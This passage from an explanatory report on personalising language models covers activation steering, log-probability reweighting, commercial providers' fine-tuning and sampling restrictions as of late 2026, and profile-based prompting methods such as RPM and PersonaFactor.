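| Film tag, accuracy | 37.5% | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| Star rating, average error | 0.516 | 0.435 | 0.332 |

The profile achieved all of the gain on film tags, two-thirds of it on citations and less than half on star ratings. PsPLUG's vectors don't correspond to any token, so nobody can type them into a prompt, and using them requires an open-weight model.

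### Activation steering

For each token it processes, a model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer reads and adds to. In a model with 8 billion weights, the list typically has 4,096 numbers. Activation steering assumes that a trait such as brevity corresponds roughly to one direction among all the ways this list can change. The basic method has four steps:

1. Collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not.
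2. Run both sets through the model, record the hidden states at one layer, and average them within each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the steering direction, v.
4. While the model answers a new request, replace each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv.

If the hidden state had only two numbers, the brief answers might average (0.9, 0.2) and the long ones (0.3, 0.4). The direction is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). At a strength of 0.5, a hidden state of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0.4). The later layers calculate from this new state, so steering can affect both the content and the phrasing of what the model writes. A negative strength would make the answers longer.

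Finding the direction by averaging takes no gradients. The direction's 4,096 numbers take up about 8 KB at 16 bits each, a thousandth of the space a typical adapter needs.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a direction for each user from ordinary conversations. When a user asks for a shorter answer or a missing step, the hidden states of the revised reply differ from those of the first one. Part of the difference concerns the topic, and part may reflect a lasting preference. Because topics vary between conversations, averaging the differences over many conversations should cancel the topic's effect and leave any lasting preference.

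Wang and colleagues simulated 40 users from LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each. A language model that had read the user's profile then compared steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics. The results are reported as Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The best setting raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 with Qwen3 8B and from 1342 to 1592 with Qwen3 32B. Gaps of that size correspond to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

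Not all of this gain was personal. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also tried directions taken from other people. The user's own direction rated 32 to 105 points higher, depending on the model and settings, equivalent to winning only 55% to 65% of comparisons. Much of what a direction captures may therefore be what most people want from a revision. As with generated adapters, tests should include a comparison with another person's data.

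### Real people and answer quality

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) tested activation steering with 14 people. The participants rated their preferences, such as budget or luxury, and then used a chatbot built on Gemma 2 9B to choose gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. Each person tried an ordinary chatbot and three steered ones. One had a slider for the steering strength, another set the strength before the chat from a few choices the person made between answers, and the third adjusted it in response to the person's messages.

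People's preferences correlated more strongly with those expressed in the answers for the steered versions (0.44) than for the ordinary chatbot (0.11). But the steered versions did not score significantly higher for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of future use. Every participant's favourite was one of the steered versions, although they disagreed about which.

The slider version gives the clearest evidence that steering caused the match. Its answers had a correlation of 0.46 with people's preferences and 0.54 with the slider setting. In the version with choices before the chat, the answers had a higher correlation with people's preferences (0.59) but almost none with steering strength (0.04). Some people had typed corrections to a bad setting. For example, one participant whom the calibration had marked as strongly budget-minded kept asking for designer gifts. The ordinary chatbot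 is also a weak baseline, because it started with no information about the person. Adding one sentence to its prompt stating their preference might have worked as well as the slider.

Steering a model too strongly damages its text. Bo and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less probable text and so is a rough sign of nonsense. In five open-weight models, steering worked well only within a limited range of strengths, which was three times as wide for some models as for others. Outside that range, perplexity rose faster than the expression of the preference.

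Steering can also work against an explicit request. When Bo and colleagues steered a model towards budget options and asked it for luxury camping gear, it still suggested ordinary tents. They consider this useful because steering adjusts the meaning of "luxury" to the person's budget. But someone who had decided to spend more this time would see it as a failure to follow instructions.

Some preferences are much easier to steer than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they looked for the layer and steering strength that expressed the preference most clearly while a judge model still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone worked well on both models. Rhyme and screenplay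 format were among the worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering suits traits that affect the whole text evenly, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines.

A direction that works on one task may fail on another. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned the strengths on short questions, and the models expressed several preferences much more weakly in summaries and emails. Combining two preferences lowered the average expression score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination. The methods that expressed both preferences most clearly often made the text incoherent. With four preferences, most methods expressed them weakly or not at all. This is a serious limitation because most people have more than one preference.

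*FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores a pair of directions for each of a person's past interactions and averages only those most relevant to the new request, instead of using one fixed direction for everything the person asks. It finds these directions by running the same past question and answer through the model twice, once with context about the user and once with irrelevant context. Because the answer is the same both times, the difference between the runs reflects the context rather than the content. Du and colleagues report better results than with prompting, adapters or reward models, especially when a user has little history or changing tastes.

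### What a few log-probabilities permit

Log-probabilities are no help with activation steering, but token reweighting can work in a limited form with those of a few likely tokens.

Liu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, a closed model that returned the top five log-probabilities. The service did not let them continue from a partial answer, so they could steer only one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, answered with A, B, C or D. They took the shifts from a Llama 2 7B model trained on news articles, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The test favoured the method because the researchers had searched for training articles about the test questions.

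For personalisation, the same approach could adjust a predicted star rating or a choice between two drafts labelled A and B, but it cannot make a whole email sound like the person sending it. Even if a service allowed continuation from any token, the software could only reorder the few tokens on the list, which might not include the word the person would use. Some services may accept a fixed adjustment to the score of a chosen token. Lowering the score of "Great" could stop answers from opening with "Great question!", but it would also make "Great Britain" less likely to appear.

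Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide it. Log-probabilities for the visible answer would then be harder to use, even if the provider returned them. The hidden reasoning may already determine what the answer includes, so reweighting the visible tokens would mainly change the wording. The customer's small model would also have to calculate its shifts without that reasoning, which the large model is continuing from.

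Hidden reasoning changes what a log-probability measures too. If z is the hidden reasoning, the probability of an answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might have written. The service could report only P(y | x, z) for the reasoning that occurred. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason in two ways, one of which gives a short answer a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The true probability of the short answer is 50%, but a customer would see either 90% or 10%, and would have to sample many times to find out how strongly the model favours the kind of answer the person likes.

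## What commercial providers allow, and why

A provider decides which of these methods its customers can use on a closed model, and in 2026 several providers reduced the options. OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, the only Claude model that customers could tune was retired, and Google and Anthropic removed settings that control how their models pick tokens. But Google and Amazon extended fine-tuning to more models.

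### The position in December 2026

The table shows what each provider offers. Cells marked "not confirmed" need checking with the provider before anyone relies on them.

| Provider | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning on pairs | Log-probabilities | Sampling controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Same customers, same date | Not when a GPT-6 model reasons | GPT-5.2 rejected top-p when it reasoned; GPT-6 not confirmed |
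| Google | Four Gemini 3 models, up to 3.8 Flash | Yes, but the list of models is unclear | Not confirmed for current models | Ignored by Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash |
| Anthropic | None listed since Claude 3 Haiku | None listed | Ignored | Fixed from Claude 4.7 onwards |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and some Llama models | On 12 open-weight models | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Mistral | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Available, by one developer's account |

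Sampling controls change how software picks each token. The best known is temperature, T, which divides every token's score before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

In the earlier encryption example, the generic model opened with "Great" 59% of the time and "Encryption" 36% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the figures would be 73% and 27%. A low temperature makes a model more predictable by strengthening its existing habits, including ones the person dislikes. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, exclude unlikely tokens. None of these settings personalises an answer by itself, but they affect how much answers to the same prompt differ, which matters to anyone choosing among several.

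Anthropic has fixed these settings on its recent models. According to its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software (Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*), Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for temperatures below 1, and the service treats temperatures above 1 as 1. Customers who call Claude this way get one answer per request and no log-probabilities.

Gemini 3.8 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and returns an error if a customer asks for several answers at once. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* suggests that developers control predictability through the amount of reasoning and a fixed output format instead. Neither is a substitute, because a fixed format does not determine the wording inside it. The model also rejects any request that ends with a partly written answer for it to continue, so a customer cannot steer an answer one token at a time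 or estimate the probability of a person's email by repeated sampling.

These restrictions vary between models from the same company. In Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the example for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash still sets a temperature, and Neon, which resells access to Gemini, lists the newer Gemini 4 Argon as accepting one. Google's position on log-probabilities is less clear. Pydantic, which makes software for calling models, describes them as available only through Google Cloud, but the section of Google's parameters page it links to is missing from the July 2026 version.

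The evidence on Mistral is weak. In *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer lists temperature and top-p as fully adjustable on Mistral Large. But the customer also lists temperature as fully adjustable on Claude Opus 4.8, which contradicts Anthropic's guide.

### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's current schedule and from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

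| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lose the right to train |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions shut down |

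The last two dates are eight days apart, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 at the deadline can use the tuned model for about a week. OpenAI gave notice of the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and the schedule gives no such reason for GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model running after its shutdown date. For everyone else, the recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which will not include their tuning.

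Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, kept offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after OpenAI stopped. But new customers had to start by 31 March 2026, and Microsoft plans to retire deployments of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 31 March 2027, which gives existing customers a few more months.

### What customers can still tune

Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for 3.8 Flash on 20 November. They mention no tuning for the Gemini 4 models that Google released between October and November. Customers who want a tuned Gemini therefore can't use Google's strongest models.

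Google also still offers preference tuning, but it is less clear which models support it. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, an announcement on a Google forum, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The example code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* tunes the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, the release notes from late May to November 2026 announce supervised and reinforcement tuning for Gemini 3 models but do not mention preference tuning. Submitting a small test job before collecting thousands of preference pairs would show whether Gemini 3.5 Flash supports it.

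Claude 3 Haiku is the only Claude model that customers have been able to fine-tune. Anthropic and Amazon opened it to tuning in July 2024 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from many developers. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reported that tuning raised the model's accuracy at moderating forum comments from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%. Amazon moved the model to "legacy" status on 10 March 2026 and retired it on 10 September. Customers cannot start new tuning jobs on a legacy model, according to Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle*, so new tuning of Claude ended in March.

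In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed no other Claude among the tunable models. Bedrock customers can run newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which appear in AWS's *Models at a glance*, but they cannot train them. Unless Amazon has added one since July, no Claude model can be fine-tuned there.

Lists of tunable models can also be out of date. Amazon's July table has 15 entries, including Claude 3 Haiku, but seven were already legacy models or had been shut down, according to Amazon's lifecycle dates. The usable text models were four Amazon Nova models and three Llama models.

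Amazon customers can train models on preference pairs with SageMaker, a separate service. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists direct preference optimisation among the methods for 12 open-weight models, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to gpt-oss-120b. For Nova on Bedrock, by contrast, HKU SPACE's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, a repost of an Amazon article, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers.

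Customers could still use reinforcement fine-tuning for personalisation. The customer supplies a reward function, and the service trains the model to produce answers that score well. The function can be a set of rules or an AI judge (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). Google offers a similar choice in preview. A customer could write one person's preferences into the judge's instructions, making it a rough personal reward model. The customer would then have to test the judge against that person's real choices, because the tuned model will learn the judge's mistakes along with the preferences.

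### What a hosted service hides

Google's preference tuning gives the customer four main training settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter, a multiplier for the learning rate, and beta, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Google recommends a beta between 0.01 and 0.5. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 for the same setting, or chooses one automatically.

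Google reports the preference loss on the training pairs and, if the customer supplies a separate set, on validation pairs. The customer can't tell from either loss whether the chosen answers are becoming less probable. Someone who trains an open-weight model can check those answers' log-probabilities directly, but Google's customer has to sample answers from the tuned model and see whether they have drifted towards something the person never asked for.

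Customers are also limited in the kind of preference data they can use. OpenAI's preference tuning accepts only text, and the two answers being compared must each be the last message of a one-turn conversation. This format suits a preference for short answers, but not one about how a long conversation should develop, such as when the model should stop asking questions and give a recommendation.

Tuning may also change how a model reasons. An older version of Google Cloud's supervised tuning guide, which covered Gemini 2.5, warned that a tuned model learns to omit its reasoning, and suggested turning reasoning off or down for tuned tasks. Less reasoning does little harm when imitating someone's email style, but it could matter more for a person who wants careful advice in a particular tone.

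After a tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and propaganda. If the model fails too many test examples in a category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. The customer can then revise the training data and try again. The violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, so a model tuned to imitate a crime novelist's books might have trouble passing. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own safety tests, because its checks may not cover everything that matters for their use.

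A customer of a hosted service gets a name for calling the tuned model, but not the adapter's weights. When the provider retires the base model, the tuned version stops working too, and the customer is left with only the training data. Amazon also allows a model's developer to raise prices for at least the last three months before the model is retired.

A provider can also retire a tunable model before customers can tune its successor. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer said their production service ran on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026, while no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. Google opened limited supervised tuning of the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 20 May, but supervised tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash did not reach preview until 22 June, five days after the planned shutdown. Neither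 is a Pro model like the one the customer used. Anyone who depends on a tuned model should have a prompted version ready and know in advance how much worse it performs.

### A thousand people or one support desk

Google Cloud gives every project a default quota of at least one tuning job at a time, shared across all regions and models (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*). Assuming each job takes an hour, training 1,000 personal models one after another would take about 42 days. In an Amazon example from AWS News Feed's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026), a job took an hour and a half and cost $2.18. At that rate, 1,000 models would take about 62 days and cost $2,180.

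The cost is modest, and customers can ask Google for a larger quota. Running ten jobs at a time would cut the 42 days to about four. But the operator would have to repeat the training as people's preferences changed, and whenever the provider retired the base model. By comparison, Tan and colleagues trained a personal adapter on open-weight models in about 20 seconds. At that rate, one machine could train adapters for 1,000 people in under six hours.

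Getting enough data is a more serious obstacle. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for a tuning job. A support desk with thousands of old conversations can supply that many quickly, but few people will make 500 choices between pairs of answers. Collecting even 100 choices from each of 1,000 people would take 100,000 judgements.

Whether tuning saves money also depends on the number of requests. Suppose tuning costs $2.18 and lets the customer drop 1,000 tokens of instructions from every prompt. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each request becomes a tenth of a cent cheaper, and the tuning pays for itself after 2,180 requests. A support desk that handles 500 requests a day would recover the cost in under five days. A person who makes five requests a day would need more than 14 months, by which time the provider might have retired the model. Amazon charges the same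 to run its tuned Nova models as the originals. On Google, tuned Gemini 3 models use up a customer's reserved capacity faster than the originals, which would delay the break-even point.

Hosted tuning is therefore much better suited to adapting a model to one use case than to many individuals. A firm with many customers can train a single model on all their preference pairs, with a short profile of the relevant customer in each prompt. The model can then learn how to use a profile, so a new customer needs only a profile, not a separate tuning job. This approach may serve unusual people less well.

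### The reasons for restriction

OpenAI says it is closing its fine-tuning service because customers no longer need it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company wrote that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI had previously expected the great majority of organisations to develop models customised to their industry, business or use case.

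The claim is plausible for length, layout and tone, which people can describe in a sentence or two, but it is hard to test. Developers on OpenAI's forum reported that supervised tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models, and the company added no newer ones during the wind-down. Customers can therefore compare a prompted GPT-5.5 only with a tuned GPT-4.1. Finding out whether tuning still adds anything would require a tuned GPT-5.5.

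Some customers disagree, based on their own experience. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 writes that a prompt and retrieved documents are not enough for a consistent personality. This is limited evidence, since it is one report and the developer may not have tried the newest models. But personality is a likely exception to OpenAI's claim, because it has to stay consistent through a long conversation and is harder to describe than a format. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another developer complains that the closure hurts the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

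Others object to losing their investment. A contributor to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asks whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini will be wasted once the base model is no longer available. It largely will be for anyone who has not yet recovered the cost, though they can reuse the preference pairs elsewhere.

Cost to the provider is probably another reason. A service has to support training on each new model, test the results and keep many tuned versions available, including some that hardly anyone uses. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks a few companies train models continuously while most improve the prompts and software around a model. Arize and Tessl, which published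 Sawers's article, both sell products to that majority, so they have an interest in this account. A forum contributor guesses that OpenAI is short of computing capacity, but OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

Providers also have reason to be cautious about misuse and copying. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and detailed probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does, which can help a competitor imitate it. These risks are a stronger argument for withholding log-probabilities than for ending fine-tuning, because a provider can test a tuned model before releasing it to the customer, as OpenAI does, but cannot take back probabilities it has already returned. Misuse also does not appear in the passages that Sawers quotes from OpenAI's email, and Google's decision to extend tuning suggests that the risk is manageable for at least some models.

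It is less clear why providers have removed sampling controls. *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes* assumes that Google had safety and technical reasons, and argues that customers need the controls for consistent support answers, varied marketing copy and reproducible code. The post goes too far in treating a temperature of 0 as a guarantee of identical output, since some variation remains even then, according to Google's parameters page. But it is right that firms have lost the most direct way to make their support answers vary less. A more detailed prompt can narrow what the model is likely to write, but it doesn't remove the randomness in how the model picks words.

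### The case for wider access

Researchers particularly want more access because they need to repeat and check each other's work. After 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun an experiment on a personalised GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's ordinary service, even with the original preference pairs. Fixed sampling settings cause a milder problem. A team can still run a study on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it can't match an earlier study's temperature, so a difference between the results may have nothing to do with personalisation.

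The public also has an interest in checking providers' claims that prompting has made fine-tuning unnecessary. Independent researchers could test this by tuning and prompting the same current model for the same people. If the model is closed and has no tuning service, only its provider can run that test. Researchers can make a similar comparison with open-weight models, but the result may differ for a stronger model that follows instructions better.

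Giving everyone full access would risk misuse and copying. The forum author instead proposes three tiers: limited controls for anonymous users, full controls for verified paying developers, and custom terms for companies under contract. Payment shows that a customer can be identified and held to account, but it is a poor test of a researcher's purpose, and requiring it would exclude some academics. A structured scheme for research access could verify the institution and the project, limit requests, and record what each team did.

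Providers already run schemes of this kind in cybersecurity. Google gives approved customers a more permissive version of Gemini 4 for defensive work through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Google Cloud has offered in preview since September 2026, lifts some of Claude's default restrictions for verified organisations. Google also lets applications label requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it need not act against a whole project over one person's violation. These programmes show that a provider can vet organisations and grant them different permissions, though they do not give access to weights or log-probabilities.

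Research on personalisation would need much less access than the full weights. To measure whether a model already favours the way a person writes, a researcher needs the log-probability the model assigns to emails that the person supplied. To compare tuning with prompting, the researcher needs to tune a current model and keep the tuned version available until others have checked the result. The provider could run the computation on its own machines and return only the total log-probability of each email. This would reveal far less about the model than the full list of token probabilities that Hiranandani and colleagues' "logit mode" would require.

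## Putting a person's preferences into the prompt

Any closed model can take a person's preferences in its prompt, and the work lies in choosing what to add. A full procedure has five steps:

1. Write a profile, or have a language model infer one from the user history.
2. Retrieve past items that could help with the current request.
3. Decide which of the person's preferences apply to this request.
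4. Place the chosen preferences and past items in the prompt, close to the request.
5. Update the profile when the person corrects an answer or changes their mind.

### From raw history to a finished prompt

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to explain how to set up two-step login. She wants to send the explanation to her mother, who has never used it. Her history contains five items:

| Item in the history | What it suggests | Does it apply here? |
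|---|---|---|
| Chose two sentences on encryption over a full page, just before a meeting | Wants short answers when she is in a hurry | No, her mother needs every step |
| Deleted "Great question!" from three drafts | Dislikes opening compliments | Yes |
| Changed "authenticate" to "log in" in an email to customers | Uses everyday words for readers without technical knowledge | Yes |
| Asked for vegetarian recipes | Eats no meat | No, it is off the topic |
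| Wrote to her mother about a broken printer | Gives her mother numbered steps in a warm tone | Yes, and it can serve as an example |

The first item shows why a profile should record when a preference holds. "Likes short answers" could cut steps that her mother needs, but "likes short answers before meetings" should not. The finished prompt might read:

> About the user: She dislikes opening compliments. For readers without technical knowledge she uses everyday words, such as "log in" instead of "authenticate".
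>
> An earlier message from the user to the same reader: "Hi Mum, three steps. 1. Turn the printer off. 2. Count to ten. 3. Turn it on again. Ring me if it sulks."
>
> Use this information only where it suits the request and the reader.
>
> Request: Explain how to set up two-step login. It's for my mother, who has never used it.

If she changes "verification code" to "the number on your phone" before sending the answer, the software can save both versions as new evidence of her preferences. One edit is a weak reason to rewrite the profile, but several similar edits would justify adding a line to it.

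### Examples, summaries and retrievers

A user's history can enter the prompt as raw examples or as a summary. *RPM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Its first three tasks come from LaMP. The fourth is to predict how a country's people answer survey questions, with each of 46 countries treated as one user.

| Method | Film tag, accuracy | Star rating, average error | Paper title, ROUGE-1 | Survey answer, accuracy |
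|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 43.0% | 0.361 | 0.446 | 56.2% |
| Random past examples | 49.5% | 0.333 | 0.455 | 69.5% |
| Similar past examples | 52.6% | 0.363 | 0.462 | 77.3% |
| Summary profile | 52.5% | 0.331 | 0.463 | 79.5% |
| Fermi, automatic prompt improvement | 52.6% | 0.328 | 0.465 | 80.0% |
| RPM | 56.1% | 0.259 | 0.492 | 85.2% |

Summaries and similar examples did about equally well, except at predicting star ratings, where similar reviews were no better than no history and random reviews did better. A past review of another kettle matches the topic of a new kettle review, but it may reveal little about how harshly the person rates products.

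The choice of retriever, the software that picks past items, therefore matters. It can pick the most recent items, those that share keywords with the request, or those with a similar meaning. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, instead trained retrievers to favour past items that improved the model's output. They put one item at a time in the prompt and compared the output with what the person had written. This method needs only text from the main model, but it also needs past cases with known answers.

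No retriever was best for every request, so they trained another model to choose among six options, one of which was to add no history. Their best method improved on an unpersonalised model by an average of 15.3% across LaMP's seven tasks, with gains from 1.0% to 33.8%.

There is no fixed rule for how many items to include. Kim and colleagues used three by default and found that more helped. *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2025) used 50 past items for headlines and tweets but only seven for paper titles, because each title came with a long abstract. The first few items usually bring most of the gain, so it makes sense to start with three to ten and add more only while results improve on examples set aside for testing.

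Software can also improve the prompt. Over several rounds, Fermi compares the model's answers with the person's real ones and uses the mismatches to rewrite the prompt. In the comparison above, it barely beat a summary profile. It also cost about $0.32, while preparing a user's history for RPM cost $0.058.

### RPM: worked reasoning as examples

RPM, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds an account of why the person may have responded as they did. A language model does nearly all the work, through text alone:

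1. For each past request, it lists features that may have influenced the response, such as "battery died within a week" in a product review.
2. It groups similar features into factors, such as durability.
3. Software counts how the person responded when each factor was present.
4. The model sees each past request with its features, these counts and the person's actual response, and writes out reasoning that connects them.
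5. For a new request, the model extracts the features, and software retrieves the past items with the most similar features. The prompt includes those items with their reasoning, and the model reasons in the same manner before it answers.

For ratings and labels, the count in step 3 is a simple proportion:

propensity of response y given factor F = items with factor F and response y / items with factor F

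If a person gave two stars in eight of their ten reviews that mention durability, their propensity to give two stars in such reviews is 80%. Free text has no fixed set of responses to count, so the model judges whether each feature influenced what the person wrote, and in which direction.

Kim and colleagues also tested RPM's parts separately. For star ratings, adding the new request's features and the user's factor statistics to the prompt, without past examples, cut the average error from 0.361 to 0.287, nearly three-quarters of RPM's total improvement. For film tags, the same information accounted for only 3.5 of the 13.1 percentage points RPM gained, and the examples with reasoning contributed much more.

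Reasoning without this structure was unreliable. Adding past examples whose reasoning ignored the features and factors raised the rating error to 0.385, higher than with no history. Asking the model to reason step by step gave mixed results across the other methods. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* similarly found that models built for reasoning did not consistently beat ordinary ones on LaMP.

The model writes RPM's explanations after seeing the person's response, so they are plausible justifications that may not match how the person really decided. Kim and colleagues had crowd workers assess 200 examples, and the workers rated RPM's reasoning highly for clarity and fit with the user's behaviour. But the workers were not the users, and only the users could say whether the reasons were right.

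### PersonaFactor: choosing among 13 factors

RPM builds new factors for each user. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, use the same 13 for everybody. They had a language model explain why each of about 66,000 personalised answers suited its user, which produced 186,253 reasons. Software sorted the reasons into 38 clusters, and the model merged those into 13 factors:

| Group | What the answer should fit |
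|---|---|
| Knowledge and thinking | Evidence the user trusts; familiar concepts; earlier judgements; how much complexity the user can handle |
| Situation and goals | The current situation; the user's goal; limits such as time and budget |
| Self and identity | The user's view of their abilities and interests; their profession or community; their values |
| Behaviour and expression | Habits of choice; preferred style; room to decide for themselves |

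The factors work as a checklist. "Preferred style" directs the model's attention to style, and the retrieved history shows which style this person likes. Different requests call for different factors, so the method selects a few for each request in one of two ways.

The first uses log-probabilities. The model reads all 13 factors, the history and the request, and produces two texts: a judgement of which factors are relevant, and a draft answer. Software then removes one factor at a time from the prompt and scores the same texts again:

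influence of factor f on text y = log P(y | all 13 factors) − log P(y | the other 12)

Negative influences count as zero. Suppose the draft has a log-probability of −120 with all the factors, −126 without "preferred style" and −120.5 without "limits". The influence of "preferred style" is then 6 and that of "limits" is 0.5, so style matters much more to this draft.

Software puts both kinds of influence on a common scale and combines them, with a weight of 0.7 for influence on the relevance judgement and 0.3 for influence on the draft. It keeps every factor whose combined score is at least 80% of the highest and whose influence on the relevance judgement is at least 0.1.

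Scoring two existing texts under 13 changed prompts adds 26 scorings to each request. A service that returns log-probabilities only for output tokens cannot do any of them. The second selector works with text-only access because it prompts the model to list which factors apply.

Su and colleagues ran both selectors on two small open-weight models. Higher scores in the table are better, including when they are negative. A language model judged the LaMP-QA answers, and reward models scored the PersonalLLM answers.

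| Model and benchmark | History only | History and all 13 factors | Factors chosen by asking | Factors chosen by log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, LaMP-QA | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LaMP-QA | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3 8B, PersonalLLM | −0.278 | −0.188 | −0.326 | −0.172 |
| Gemma 3 4B, PersonalLLM | −0.241 | −0.198 | −0.277 | −0.184 |

Asking these models to choose factors worked worse than giving them all 13, and in three of the four rows it worked worse than giving them none. Using log-probabilities worked only slightly better than giving the full list.

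Stronger models seem to choose better. Asking the model to choose factors, rather than using them all, raised the LaMP-QA score from 0.591 to 0.614 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.742 to 0.758 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results don't show how much performance is lost without log-probabilities on such models, because Su and colleagues could run only the asking version there. But any loss would affect only one part of the method. Gemini scored 0.435 with no personal information and 0.575 with retrieved history alone, so most of its gain came from ordinary retrieval.

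The list of factors also helped. When Su and colleagues instead asked models to invent suitable factors for each request, the results were usually worse than with history alone. A user of a small model could therefore reasonably include the whole list without selecting factors from it.

### What consumer assistants offer

ChatGPT and Claude offer versions of the same steps to people who don't build their own systems. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions, a profile the user writes, as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Memory adds a profile that the system infers, and depending on the plan and region it can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response.

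Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it. They can also tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when, which gives them some control over step 3. A "Sources" list under a response may show which chat, file or email contributed to it, although the list can leave out some influences. Removing a memory takes more care, because telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat may leave behind a saved memory that came from it.

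A user can see what personalisation changes by repeating a request in a temporary chat started without memory or custom instructions. Because answers vary anyway, repeating the request a few times with and without personalisation makes the comparison more reliable.

Keeping a profile up to date is harder than creating it. OpenAI gives the example of a user planning a birthday party for next Saturday, a fact that is out of date by Sunday. A background process called "dreaming" now updates ChatGPT's memory from past chats. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, which means ChatGPT still failed to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time.

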